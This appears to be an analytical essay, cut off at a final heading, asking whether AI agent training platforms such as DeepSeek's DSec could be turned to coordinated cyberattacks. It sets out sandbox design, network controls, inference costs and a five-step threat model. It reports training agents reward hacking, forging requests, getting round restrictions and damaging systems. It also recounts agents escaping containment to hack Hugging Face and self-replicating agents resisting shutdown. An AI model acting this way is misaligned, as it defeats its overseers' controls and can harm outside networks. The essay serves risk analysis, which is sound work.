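# Dual-use risk of large-scale AI agent platforms: could training infrastructure run coordinated cyberattacks?

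## The worry and the steps it depends on

AI agent platforms are computing systems that AI developers use to train and test many AI agents at the same time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has one that has run more than 380,000 separate computing environments at once. Developers built these platforms to teach models to write software and use computers. The worry is that someone could use one to make a very large group of agents attack real networks, or that the agents could start such an attack on their own.

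### How agents train

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by running commands and using tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent asked to repair a program runs the tests, reads the error messages, edits the code and repeats this until the tests pass or its time runs out. This work uses two sets of machines. The model runs on specialised chips, which produce its next words or actions, a process called inference. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files and programs, so that an agent that deletes the wrong folder should damage only its own workspace.

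Developers teach agents this kind of work through reinforcement learning, which *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a loop. The loop begins with a rollout, one complete attempt by an agent at a training task. Software scores the attempt, often by a mechanical check such as the share of tests that the repaired program passes. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the next round of rollouts starts with the slightly changed model.

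The loop needs many sandboxes because attempts cannot share one. Each agent edits files, installs software and starts services, so a second agent in the same sandbox would find the task half done or broken. Suppose one round of training covers 500 tasks and the developer wants 64 attempts at each, to compare good attempts with bad ones. That makes 32,000 sandboxes, about the most that a single job on DeepSeek's platform may request. Some attempts also take much longer than others, and the expensive chips would sit idle if everything waited for the slowest, so developers keep starting new attempts as old ones finish. Testing a model uses sandboxes in much the same way. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that demand rose to millions of sandboxes at once during the training of a later model.

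Orchestration means starting the agents, giving them tasks and collecting their results. Orchestrated agents can still work separately, as the 32,000 in the example above do, without sharing what they find. A swarm is a group of agents that share information or divide work towards a common end. The difference matters for the argument below because a platform built for separate attempts can already run many agents but may not let them work together.

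### What dual use means

A technology is dual-use when it can serve both a harmful purpose and a harmless or protective one. Computer security has had dual-use tools for decades. In a penetration test, a security firm tries to break into a client's network, with the client's permission, and reports the weaknesses it finds. Metasploit, a free program that dates from 2003, collects ready-made attacks for these tests. Criminals can use the same program to run the same attacks without permission, because the software cannot check whether the user has it.

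AI models are also dual-use. Educated Guesswork (2026), in a draft on AI and security policy, calls them "a powerful dual-use cybersecurity tool". *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in which the attackers got past a model's safeguards by labelling the job an "authorized penetration test". Attackers can also use the software built around a model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced a hacking campaign to a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran a DeepSeek model through an agent framework called Hermes Agent. The model looked for targets and started attacks without human help, though the break-ins with confirmed effects involved manual work.

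A training platform looks like a candidate for the same treatment because most of what it does would also be useful to someone who wanted to probe thousands of networks at once. It starts thousands of machines in seconds, installs tools on each, gives every agent a task, records what happens and then discards the machines.

### The argument in five steps

The size of AI agent platforms makes them a danger to outside networks only if five things are true.

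1. Platforms of this scale exist. Somebody operates a system that can run many thousands of sandboxes at once, with enough inference behind it to keep agents working in them.
2. They can be pointed at outside targets. A sandbox reaches machines beyond the platform only if it has outbound access, meaning permission to do so, or if an agent finds a way around the lack of it.
3. The agents are skilled enough to do harm. They can find and use weaknesses in networks that real people run and defend, as opposed to practice targets.
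4. Large numbers or coordination add harm beyond what a few agents do.
5. Attackers could not easily get the same capacity elsewhere, for instance by renting ordinary cloud computers and running a freely available model on them.

Steps 1 to 3 are enough to show that an attack from a training platform could happen, but not that the platform would contribute much to the damage. If step 4 is false, a handful of agents on a rented server could do about as much damage as 100,000 on a platform, and the danger lies in the agents' skill. If step 5 is false, and every training platform in the world were secured, attackers would mostly switch to another supplier.

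Step 1 is also easy to misjudge because published figures usually count sandboxes, the environments in which agents work. An agent may use several sandboxes, and a sandbox is idle while its agent waits for the model's next decision. So 380,000 sandboxes are not equivalent to 380,000 hackers working at the same time.

### Three routes to an attack

The five steps leave out who starts the attack, and the answer changes how much each step matters.

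In owner misuse, the company or government that runs the platform uses it to attack somebody else's network. All five steps have to hold, but step 2 is the easiest to satisfy because the owner controls the network rules. Step 5 is slightly different here. Since the owner already has the capacity, the step depends on whether the platform offers anything that the owner's other computers would not.

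An outsider could gain the capacity by stealing an employee's login, copying the platform's software or buying time on a commercial service under a false description. This route also needs all five steps. It depends most on step 5, because an outsider can compare options and will presumably take whatever is cheapest and least closely watched. Step 2 is harder than it is for an owner, since the outsider has to get past the owner's controls and stay unnoticed. A stolen login may give access to the whole running system for a few hours, while stolen software comes without the roughly 160 servers that make up one unit of DeepSeek's platform and without the chips that run the model.

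The remaining route is the unprompted attack, in which agents go after outside systems without being told to. It needs steps 2 and 3. Steps 1 and 4 affect how large the attack could get, but a single capable agent that can reach outside systems is enough to begin one. Step 5 does not apply, because no attacker is looking for capacity. This route also needs a premise that the five steps don't contain, which is that agents will sometimes choose to attack. They might do so through reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, for example by taking the answers from another company's server. The premise is no longer hypothetical. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, a news briefing from July 2026, reported that OpenAI models had broken out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into Hugging Face, a company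 that hosts AI models.

### Who has made the argument

The five-step argument has no standard published version. Its parts appear separately in writing about military hacking, self-copying software and escaped agents.

By Lee's account, engineers were building industrial-scale tools for cyberattacks years before anyone thought of giving the job to an AI agent. One example is QScan, a scanning platform whose many worker machines searched for weak points and reported to central servers. The contractors who built it worked for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army.

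The closest early precedent for the platform argument is about weapons. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, warned of fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state. They thought two groups of researchers had missed the danger. Writers on AI safety had tied loss of control to a future superintelligence and said little about how it would do damage. Military ethicists had concentrated on "killer robots", which, unlike software, stop when they run out of fuel and ammunition.

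Dubber and Lazar base their case for feasibility on the "kill chain", a seven-stage model of a cyberattack developed by the arms company Lockheed Martin. It runs from reconnaissance, through building and delivering the attack, to the attacker's final goal inside the network. For every stage but the last, they point to AI tools that already did the job alone or nearly so. The missing part was an orchestrator, which they call an "operations module", that would take a broad order, split it into tasks, pass them to specialised modules and revise the plan based on the results. Tools for individual stages are fairly weak evidence that the whole chain would work, because an early error spoils everything after it. Dubber and Lazar concede much of this. They call a reliable operations module a technical possibility rather than a fact, and they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a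 complete system.

Dubber and Lazar make two further claims to explain why such agents could cause a catastrophe rather than just be a new hacking tool. The first is that states have reasons to aim them at power, water and fuel supplies, because threatening to cut these off gives a government leverage over its rivals. A small state might even want a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate after the state itself had fallen. Governments in a race would then deploy these systems before testing them properly. The second claim is that an agent could survive the loss of any single site if it spread copies of itself across the world's networks or split one model over many machines, and defenders could never be sure they had found every piece. Dubber and Lazar admit that slow and unreliable connections would hamper a split model, but they treat this as an engineering problem that well-funded states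 might solve within a few years.

They also answer three objections. One is that autonomous agents are too brittle. They reply that network traffic follows strict published formats, which makes it far easier to interpret than a battlefield, and that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 did more than $14 billion of damage with no ability to adapt. I think this only partly answers the objection. The worms show how fragile networks are, but they needed no judgement, so they are weak evidence about whether an agent can carry out a long plan.

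They list past breaches in which intruders took hundreds of gigabytes before anyone reacted, in response to the objection that copies of a large model would be too bulky to move unnoticed. They also doubt that an international ban would work, because attack software is cheap, easy to deny and hard to inspect. Their example is the Shadow Brokers, a group that published attack tools the US National Security Agency had developed. Criminals quickly began using those tools.

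Much, but not all, of this applies to training platforms. Dubber and Lazar deal mainly with steps 3 and 4, and they mention that an agent could copy itself out of its development environment, which is close to the unprompted route. They do not discuss a training platform as the base for an attack. By their reasoning it would be a poor one, because they regard a model in a single data centre as fragile, and a platform is housed in known buildings with an owner who can cut the power. Their point about cheap attack software also counts against step 5.

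Later warnings came in response to events. In late 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign that it believed to be the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, concluded from an experiment with a self-copying AI worm that some agents might come to live off internet infrastructure, beyond human control. After the escapes of summer 2026, MINT Lab's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) collected reactions, including the commentator Roon's warning that limited escapes might lead to agents copying themselves out and replicating. By September the word "swarm" had reached the general news. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had divided up the work in the Hugging Face attack.

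DeepSeek published its platform paper that same month, but the coverage cited here does not make the full argument. TechNode's *DeepSeek details DSec sandbox infrastructure for agent training* (2026) covered the platform's size and functions. A longer Chinese commentary by AI唱反调, *DeepSeek新论文摊牌DSec* (2026), treated sandboxes as a competitive advantage and the agents' cheating during training as an early warning about alignment, but did not raise attacks on outside targets. The ten issues of Clark's newsletter up to *Import AI 482* covered the returns from larger swarms and OpenAI's efforts to secure its training environment, but not DeepSeek's platform. In the paper itself, Huang and colleagues call agents untrustworthy, citing corrupted file systems, exhausted resources and interference with system components. These harms could disrupt training or other work on the same machines.

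## How a platform runs hundreds of thousands of agents

Platforms as large as step 1 requires already exist. The best documented is DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec), which has hosted the sandboxes for all of DeepSeek's agent training and testing from its V3.2 model to V4.1. Huang and colleagues describe it in enough detail to trace a sandbox request through the whole system.

### One request from start to finish

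Before an agent attempts a training task, such as fixing a bug in a program, the training software sends DSec a request for a sandbox. This software runs on the servers that hold the AI chips. The request specifies the kind of sandbox, the files and programs to put in it, limits on processor time and memory, how long it may sit idle, and which network services it may reach. One example in the paper sets limits of four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and 300 seconds of idle time.

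DSec first checks who is asking and whether that account may create sandboxes. Accounts can belong to people, programs or agents, and each works within a project with a resource quota. An authorised agent can set up a sub-project and give it part of the quota, so a person does not have to approve every new sandbox. The agent cannot grant permissions it lacks, and the sub-project cannot exceed its parent project's limits.

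A program called the placement engine then chooses a machine. It rules out machines that are unhealthy or lack the right hardware, picks a few of the others at random and takes the least busy of those. It picks at random because thousands of requests can arrive in under a second, and if every copy of the engine looked for the emptiest machine in the system, they would all send their sandboxes to the same one. The engine's information about each machine is also slightly out of date, so a manager program on the chosen machine checks its own free capacity and can refuse the request, in which case the engine tries another machine.

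The manager program builds the sandbox from separate layers, which hold an operating system, the task's own code and a set of tools. In one week of early 2026 the platform's containers, the most common kind of sandbox, used 11,266 operating-system layers and 102,171 task layers. Programs opened only 4% to 13% of the data in the sandboxes that Huang and colleagues sampled, so copying every file to each machine would waste a lot of time. DSec instead fetches data from shared storage when a program needs it. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten machines, the whole batch of tasks finished in about 35 minutes this way, compared with over an hour when the machines downloaded everything first.

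The model, running on the AI chips, writes a command. The training software sends it to DSec's gateway, which forwards it to the right machine. A small program inside the sandbox then runs the command and returns the output. The gateway is the only permitted connection between the AI chips and the sandboxes. DeepSeek keeps the two apart because sandboxes run untrusted code and may have access to outside networks. Changes to the sandbox last from one command to the next, so an agent that installs a library can still use it an hour later. Half of the containers close within about 17 minutes, but at least 1% stay open for more than three hours.

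Long attempts used to be fragile because the program that passes commands and replies between the model and the sandbox ran on the same servers as the AI chips and stopped whenever another job took over those chips. Since V4.1, that program has run on DSec. If a training job loses its chips, DSec can pause the job's sandboxes, take back much of their memory and resume them later.

When the agent finishes, the training software runs the task's tests and turns the results into a score. It then sends DSec an instruction to remove the sandbox. If that instruction never arrives, DSec removes the sandbox once its time limit passes.

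The model runs elsewhere, so someone who took over DSec alone would have a very large number of small computers but no model to direct them. This makes the platform less useful to an intruder than its size suggests, although an owner has both the computers and the model.

### Why security tasks get stronger isolation

DSec offers four kinds of sandbox because stronger isolation costs more memory and takes longer to start:

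- Function calls handle short jobs, such as compiling a piece of code, in containers that DSec keeps ready and reuses.
- Containers have their own files and programs but share a kernel, the core of the operating system, with other containers. Most software-engineering tasks use them.
- MicroVMs are small virtual machines, each with its own kernel. Huang and colleagues recommend them for security tasks and for tasks in which an agent operates a computer.
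- Full virtual machines imitate a complete computer and suit tasks that need Android or heavy graphics.

The kernel controls access to memory, files and hardware for every program on it. If an agent crashes a shared kernel or takes control of it, every container on that kernel is at risk. Security tasks make this more likely because they require agents to exploit software flaws, and a misdirected attack can hit the platform. In one such task on DSec, attack commands meant for a separate target machine ran inside the agent's own container and crashed its kernel. DeepSeek limits such damage by placing groups of containers inside a virtual machine, which adds another barrier between the containers and the physical server.

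Other developers isolate their agents differently. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, gives every coding attempt its own microVM so that model-written code never shares a kernel with other attempts. Amazon's platform, Sandman, uses containers with a shared kernel, and its engineers say they do not claim that it protects a container from a malicious one on the same machine.

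### How 380,000 sandboxes fit on 160 machines

DeepSeek runs several copies of DSec, which it calls scale units. One unit has nearly 160 machines, with a total of 30,000 processor cores and about 250 TB of memory. It serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. It can create more than 5,000 a second, and about 380,000 exist at once at its peak.

Dividing the unit's resources evenly at that peak gives each sandbox very little:

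| | Whole unit | Per machine | Per sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | 380,000 | about 2,400 | 1 |
| Processor cores | 30,000 | about 190 | 0.08 |
| Memory | 250 TB | about 1.6 TB | 0.66 GB |

Each sandbox gets about 0.08 processor cores, the share shown in the table, which is a hundredth of what an eight-core laptop has. This works because sandboxes request far more processor time than they use. About 90% of them average no more than 5% of their request, so one of these that requests a full core needs at most 0.05 cores on average, less than its share. A sandbox is busy while it starts up, carries out a command or runs the tests at the end, and it waits for the model the rest of the time. DeepSeek can therefore promise the same cores to many sandboxes at once, a practice known as overcommitting.

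Memory is harder to share because a waiting sandbox keeps its files and programs in memory. DSec lets microVMs on the same machine use one copy of the files they have in common, which reduced peak memory use by 40% in a test. A second mechanism finds data that a microVM has not used for a while and returns the space to the machine.

The shares in the table are approximate. When a unit is more than 80% full, DSec sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines. At busy times, 200 of these machines take about 30% of the overflow. If the figure of 380,000 includes sandboxes on rented machines, each sandbox had slightly more room than the table shows.

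The peak also could not have consisted mainly of microVMs, the better-isolated sandboxes. DeepSeek has run up to 3,200 containers on one machine without trouble, but only 800 microVMs. At 800 per machine, 160 machines would hold 128,000 microVMs. These figures are not hard limits, but they suggest that a unit devoted to security tasks in microVMs would hold roughly a third of the headline number.

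The number of sandboxes open at once is probably well below 380,000 most of the time. If that many were open all day and the platform served only 3 million in total, the average sandbox would have to last about three hours, but half of them close within about 17 minutes.

Even so, DeepSeek has kept expanding the platform. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that, for V4.1, the number of containers one machine could hold without slowing down rose from roughly 1,000 to more than 2,500. The report's figure of millions of sandboxes at once is a total for many machines across several units. At 380,000 sandboxes per unit, a million would need about three units, or fewer than 500 machines.

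### Other published platforms

The most useful published comparison is with Amazon's platform. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. One DSec unit creates about that many in a day. Each Amazon run used an average of about 26,000 sandboxes over its whole length. The largest number of attempts that one group of runs needed at the same time was 1,728.

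Sandman reached its peak of 11,858 simultaneous sandboxes later, when the team scaled up production jobs. Each of those sandboxes had only a tenth of a virtual processor and 128 MB of memory, while the standard size for the training runs was two virtual processors and 8 GB. The peak is therefore weak evidence of how many full-sized coding environments Sandman could run.

Much of the gap with DSec comes from overcommitting. Sandman reserves everything a sandbox requests for as long as the sandbox exists. On one of its server types, memory runs out after 21 standard sandboxes, although the processors could handle 46. The 198 sandboxes that Yan and colleagues sampled used about 10% of their reserved processor time and 2% of their reserved memory. Amazon's sandboxes were mostly idle too, but Sandman did not give their spare capacity to others.

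Creating many sandboxes at once also strained the services they shared, such as the one that assigns network addresses. When Amazon's engineers sent Sandman 10,000 requests together, the last sandbox took just over five minutes to become usable. An earlier evaluation had sent requests with no rate limit and disrupted other teams' jobs. A company that owns thousands of processors may therefore still need a good deal of engineering before it can use them as an agent platform.

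Sandboxes are nevertheless a small part of a platform's cost. For three of the four groups of training runs, Yan and colleagues estimated that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the AI chips. Nearly all the money goes on training the model and on inference, so the number of sandboxes is a poor guide to what a platform costs to run.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described a platform of similar size to DSec. It wrote that training its Composer model required "hundreds of thousands of concurrent sandboxed coding environments", and it adapted the system from one it had built for customers' background agents. A commercial agent service and a training platform can therefore share most of their infrastructure, which matters for the route in which an outsider rents capacity. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) described DSec in similar terms in April, five months before DeepSeek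 published the detailed figures.

Most other published numbers are smaller. The Chinese video company Kuaishou reports tens of thousands of simultaneous sandboxes in its *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026). The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), which covers agents that operate phones and computers, gives a maximum of 10,000, and the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) mentions thousands. The biggest platforms may be missing from this list. AI唱反调 says OpenAI and Anthropic are developing their own systems privately.

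The Chinese developer Moonshot AI used more than 51 million sandboxes to train and test its Kimi K3 model, according to *Kimi K3 Technical Report Clearly explained* and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. This figure is a total for the whole project, and one DSec unit would reach it in 17 ordinary days, so it does not show that Moonshot's platform is larger than DeepSeek's.

Moonshot's platform matters more for step 5 of the argument, the claim that attackers could not easily get similar capacity elsewhere. Moonshot and its partner kvcache-ai released the software, AgentENV, on 27 July 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use it, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. DeepSeek has not released all of DSec, and AI唱反调 points out that DeepSeek's paper gives outsiders design ideas, not working code.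 However, Huang and colleagues released some of DSec's storage software through the AgentENV project. An attacker no longer has to steal software for running large numbers of sandboxes, but would still need servers, a model and the chips to run the model.

### Why 380,000 sandboxes are not 380,000 agents working together

Since V4.1, DeepSeek has used two sandboxes for each attempt at a task, one for the agent and its tools and one for the program that manages the attempt. Sandman runs the final tests in a separate sandbox so nothing the agent changed in its own sandbox can affect the score. If every attempt on DSec used two sandboxes, a peak of 380,000 sandboxes would mean 190,000 attempts.

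Some of those attempts may be paused. A paused sandbox still exists while its training job waits for AI chips, but no model is directing it. Even in an active attempt, the sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model. Yan and colleagues found that this wait took up 74% to 91% of a sandbox's life, and *Kimi K3 Technical Report Clearly explained* puts the figure for Kimi K3 at up to 98%. The agent is not necessarily idle during that time, because the model may be working on its next step. The number of agents that can make progress at once depends on the chips available for inference, and Huang and colleagues do not say how many DeepSeek has.

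The sandboxes also belong to different jobs. Each job can have at most 32,000 sandboxes, so a peak of 380,000 requires at least 12 jobs, and probably many more, since a typical container job creates only thousands. Each job has its own tasks and may be training or testing a different model. DeepSeek separates experiments across its units so that one faulty job cannot use up the others' resources.

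Even within a job, agents normally work alone, because training compares several attempts at the same task, usually eight in Amazon's runs. If the agents could copy from each other, it would be much harder to tell which attempt was responsible for a good result.

Building a swarm takes additional software. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced Agent Swarm, a system that splits a complex task into parts and gives them to agents working at the same time. DeepSeek has experimented with a similar Agent Team mode, in which a lead agent creates teammates, exchanges messages with them and tracks the work on a shared task board. The teammates all edit the same copy of the code. When DeepSeek trains agents in this mode, it rewards them for delegating and communicating.

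*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls these experiments preliminary and reports no team size near the platform's peak. Still, they make it less reassuring that DSec's usual jobs keep agents apart. The training method calls for that separation, and DeepSeek can already train a model to work in a team.

### What the agents may reach

DeepSeek sets network permissions separately for each task. Each request for a sandbox lists the services the sandbox may use. For example, the list might allow a public library of Python software but not the equivalent for JavaScript. The machine then rejects any of the sandbox's traffic that falls outside the list. The training software can change the list during a task, because some stages need more access than others.

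For an owner, outbound access is mainly a setting in the request. An owner can still use DSec to run agents with very limited access, and the filter applies to each sandbox separately, so giving one task broad access does not have to open the network to the others.

Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access and found that all six could reach the internet. The ordinary version of the software had created them, but only a modified version installed the block on outbound access. Amazon has since changed Sandman so that it applies the label only when it also installs the block.

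Developers also have practical reasons to leave some network access open. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference solutions to programming tasks under different conditions, and 11 received a different verdict when the sandbox had no outbound access. Training on such verdicts would reward or punish an agent for the state of the network rather than for its work.

### How agents misbehaved on DSec

Huang and colleagues report that agents searched the platform's files and communication channels for leaked answers. Some tried to forge user requests or alter basic system programs to avoid checks. After DeepSeek restricted access to these files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down.

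Other agents searched the network for services they could reach from their sandboxes, and used software-download services to find existing solutions to their tasks. Any list of permitted services has this weakness, because a sandbox may need a download service for ordinary programming work, and that service can also contain solutions to the agent's task.

Some of the damage was accidental. One agent crashed a kernel while running an overly broad file search. Another started a command that never stopped producing output, and the platform's logs grew by tens of gigabytes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also reports that agents deleted essential system files and exploited recently disclosed flaws in the software around them. DeepSeek treats a crash caused by an agent as a failed attempt and sends a warning signal to the training system, so that breaking the environment does not become a successful strategy.

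This record is direct evidence for the unprompted route. The agents had ordinary tasks, and nobody had asked them to get past the platform's controls. They did so because it seemed to offer an answer or a better score. The record is weaker evidence about attacks on outsiders, because the breaches that Huang and colleagues describe affected DeepSeek's own systems, and fetching public code from a permitted service is very different from breaking into a company's network. Huang and colleagues also give examples without saying how often each kind of behaviour occurred. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that DeepSeek "frequently" saw attempted cheating and accidental crashes, but gives no rate.

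DeepSeek's controls limit which files, communication channels and network services an agent can use. Huang and colleagues say these measures address only part of the problem and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour. They expect to keep strengthening the platform as the models improve.

Some of DSec's security tasks require an agent to exploit a vulnerability. Agents on the platform therefore already practise part of what an attacker does, though against targets that DeepSeek supplies. Huang and colleagues do not discuss offensive use against outside networks, either by DeepSeek or by somebody who gains access to the platform. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls the model's security skills dual-use and encourages people to use them for defence, but that advice is about the model, which anyone can download, not the platform that trained it.

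## What would have to change before a platform could attack outside targets

An attack operation needs computers, a way to reach its targets, a model to direct the work, and some means of choosing targets and telling whether an attack has worked. A training platform has plenty of computers, but access to the rest depends on who wants to use it. The gap sizes below are rough judgements, based mainly on DSec's published design.

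| What an attack needs | What the platform has | Gap for the owner | Gap for an outsider | Gap for agents acting unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and agent software | Hundreds of thousands of sandboxes | None | Small with a working login | None |
| Outbound access | A list of permitted services | Small | Depends on the stolen account's rights | Large unless the controls have a flaw |
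| Addresses that defenders cannot quickly block or trace | Addresses that lead back to the owner | Large for a company, smaller for a state | Blocking is a problem, tracing much less so | Small at first |
| Inference | Separate servers with AI chips | None | Large | None while the job runs |
| Real targets | Practice targets | Small | Small | Small |
| Goals that last days or weeks | Mostly short tasks | Moderate | Moderate | Small |
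| A way to judge success | Automatic tests | Moderate | Moderate | None if a stolen answer raises the score |

### Reaching real networks

DSec's lists of permitted services work for training because the developer knows beforehand what a task requires. An intruder often learns which machine to attack next only partway through, for example when a file on one computer contains a password for another. An owner who wanted to attack real networks would therefore have to make the small change of replacing the lists with nearly open internet access.

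Someone who steals an account that can create sandboxes could request wider access in the same way, unless DeepSeek limits what each account can request. An attacker who copies the software and runs it on other machines avoids this obstacle because they set the rules.

An agent inside a sandbox cannot simply edit the list of permitted services, so it has to find a flaw in the filter or a permitted service that gives more access than the developer intended. The download services that Huang and colleagues saw agents misuse only deliver files, so they would not let an agent log in to someone else's server.

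Attackers also need addresses that defenders can't quickly block. Machines communicate over the internet through numerical addresses, and public registers show which organisation holds each block of addresses. The machines in a data centre often share a fairly small number of addresses. A defender who sees thousands of hostile connections from one block can reject them all with a single rule, then contact the organisation that holds the block. An attacker using 100,000 sandboxes in one data centre may therefore be almost as easy to block as one using a hundred.

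A company that attacked from its own platform would leave a trail back to itself. A state could hide where its traffic comes from more easily, because its hackers may already control relay machines in other countries. A thief using the platform would benefit from the trail, since it leads investigators to the platform's owner first. Agents acting on their own might not try to hide at all. The first few minutes of their attack would look the same to the target whether or not they hid, but the owner would probably hear about it sooner if they didn't.

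### Choosing targets and knowing when an attack has worked

Training tasks come with their targets already set up. In one week of early 2026, DSec's microVMs, the sandboxes that DeepSeek recommends for security work, used 53,590 different task environments. On a real network, an agent has no task description and has to find out what is there. This gap is fairly small for an attacker who will accept any victim, since the model in the campaign that Unit 42 traced already looked for its own targets. It is larger for an attacker who wants a specific document from a particular ministry.

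Attacks also tend to last longer than training tasks. In 2026, researchers studied "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", AI systems that could run a whole campaign against a well-defended network for weeks or months without human oversight. Using industry data, they estimated that attackers usually take about three days to go from a first break-in to stealing data, while a full espionage campaign can last months or years. Most sandboxes on DSec last minutes or hours.

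The sandboxes could last longer, because DSec can save a copy of a sandbox's disk and later start a new sandbox from it. Keeping the model working toward one aim is harder, because it can only take in a limited amount of text at once. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 logged sessions in which programmers used coding agents for their daily work. In 9.7% of the sessions, the history grew so long that the agent software appears to have replaced it with a summary. An attack lasting several days would need many such summaries, and each might leave out a detail that matters later. A person or program would also have to divide the overall aim into tasks, which Dubber and Lazar assign to their "operations module".

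Some steps of an attack are as easy to check as a training task, since a password either works or it doesn't. Others are harder to check, because a stolen file may be a decoy and a defender who has noticed the intruder may watch without reacting. An attacker doesn't need a precise score, because the model isn't being trained, but the agents still need enough feedback to decide what to do next.

People could check the results of a small operation, but this becomes impractical at 100,000 agents. If each agent produced one result an hour and each result took a person one minute to check, the operation would need about 1,700 people working at any given time. An owner could have another model do the checking, but that model would work from the same ambiguous evidence and add to the inference bill.

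Most of these gaps disappear when an agent attacks without being told to. An agent that breaks into a server to steal the answers to its task already has a target and a goal. If the stolen answers are correct, the agent will pass the platform's tests, and training may reinforce the behaviour. The remaining obstacle is outbound access, so network controls matter more here than against an owner, who can switch them off.

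### What 100,000 agents would cost

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text that may be a whole word or part of one. The amount of text that a group of agents writes is easy to estimate:

tokens per second = number of agents × average tokens per second per agent

Zhu and colleagues measured typical writing speeds of about 47 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude models and 34 for OpenAI's Codex. Agents also spend time waiting for their tools, which lowers their average speed. If each agent averages 20 tokens a second, 100,000 agents would write 2 million tokens a second, or 7.2 billion an hour. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $7,200 an hour.

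Current prices vary a lot between models. DeepSeek charges $0.60 per million output tokens for V4.1-Flash outside peak hours (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*), which brings the hourly figure down to $4,320. V4.1-Flash is open-weight, so anyone with the hardware can download its parameters and run it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, costs $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), or $288,000 an hour for the same output. Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work, costs the same as Fable 5.2.

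These figures leave out most of the cost, because agents read far more than they write. The model doesn't retain earlier steps, so the agent software resends the whole history each time. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the model typically read about 119,000 tokens of history and 875 new tokens to write 214. Across all the sessions, it read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, a ratio of about 294 to 1.

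Providers make this affordable by caching, which means storing the history in a processed form so that the chips don't have to work through it again. Cached text costs much less than new text. If the 100,000 agents read and wrote in the same proportions as the coding agents, an hour would cost roughly this much:

| | Tokens per hour | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
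| Output | 7.2 billion | $4,300 | $288,000 |
| New input | 90 billion | $13,500 | $720,000 |
| Cached input | 2,025 billion | $6,100 | $1.62 million |
| Total | | about $24,000 | about $2.6 million |

The Claude column is based on cached input costing a tenth as much as new input, roughly the discount Zhu and colleagues report, and excludes any extra charge for storing text in the cache. DeepSeek's prices double during peak hours on weekdays, and other sellers' prices also change. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) recorded V4.1-Flash at DeepSeek's off-peak rates for new input and output on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on 26 November. Two days earlier, the listed price had fallen to $0.03 for new input and $0.20 for output.

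The hourly cost depends heavily on how much of the input comes from the cache. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that the share was between 84.6% and 99.5% for agents running five sets of test tasks. With V4.1-Flash, those rates would put the hourly cost at about $59,000 and $12,000 respectively. Attack agents might be closer to the lower figure, because most cache misses in the coding sessions happened when a person paused to read or type and the provider discarded the stored history during the pause.

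However, 100,000 agents with typical histories would need about 12 billion tokens of cached text at once. Yuan and colleagues warn that the histories of many simultaneous agents can exceed the chips' memory, forcing the system to move them elsewhere or process them again. DeepSeek has eased this problem. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the model's cache takes up a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk storage that the previous generation needed.

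The sandboxes would cost much less. At DSec's peak density of about 2,400 sandboxes per server, 100,000 sandboxes would fit on 42 servers. Assuming each server rents for $10 an hour, the total would be $420. The better-isolated microVMs, at 800 per server, would need 125 servers and cost $1,250. Either amount is a small fraction of the $24,000 for inference with V4.1-Flash. This is roughly in line with Amazon's platform, where sandboxes cost a few per cent as much as the AI chips. Inference is therefore the scarce resource, even with a cheap model.

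An owner would use its own chips instead of paying these prices, but it would have to take them away from training or paying customers. The release note for V4.1-Flash invites enquiries from organisations planning to run it on 2,000 chips. With that many, each chip would have to serve 50 of the 100,000 agents at the same time.

Running fewer agents costs proportionally less. A hundred agents would cost about $24 an hour with V4.1-Flash and about $2,600 an hour with Claude Fable 5.2. An attacker who can do enough damage with a hundred agents does not need DeepSeek's scale.

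### Whether attackers need a training platform at all

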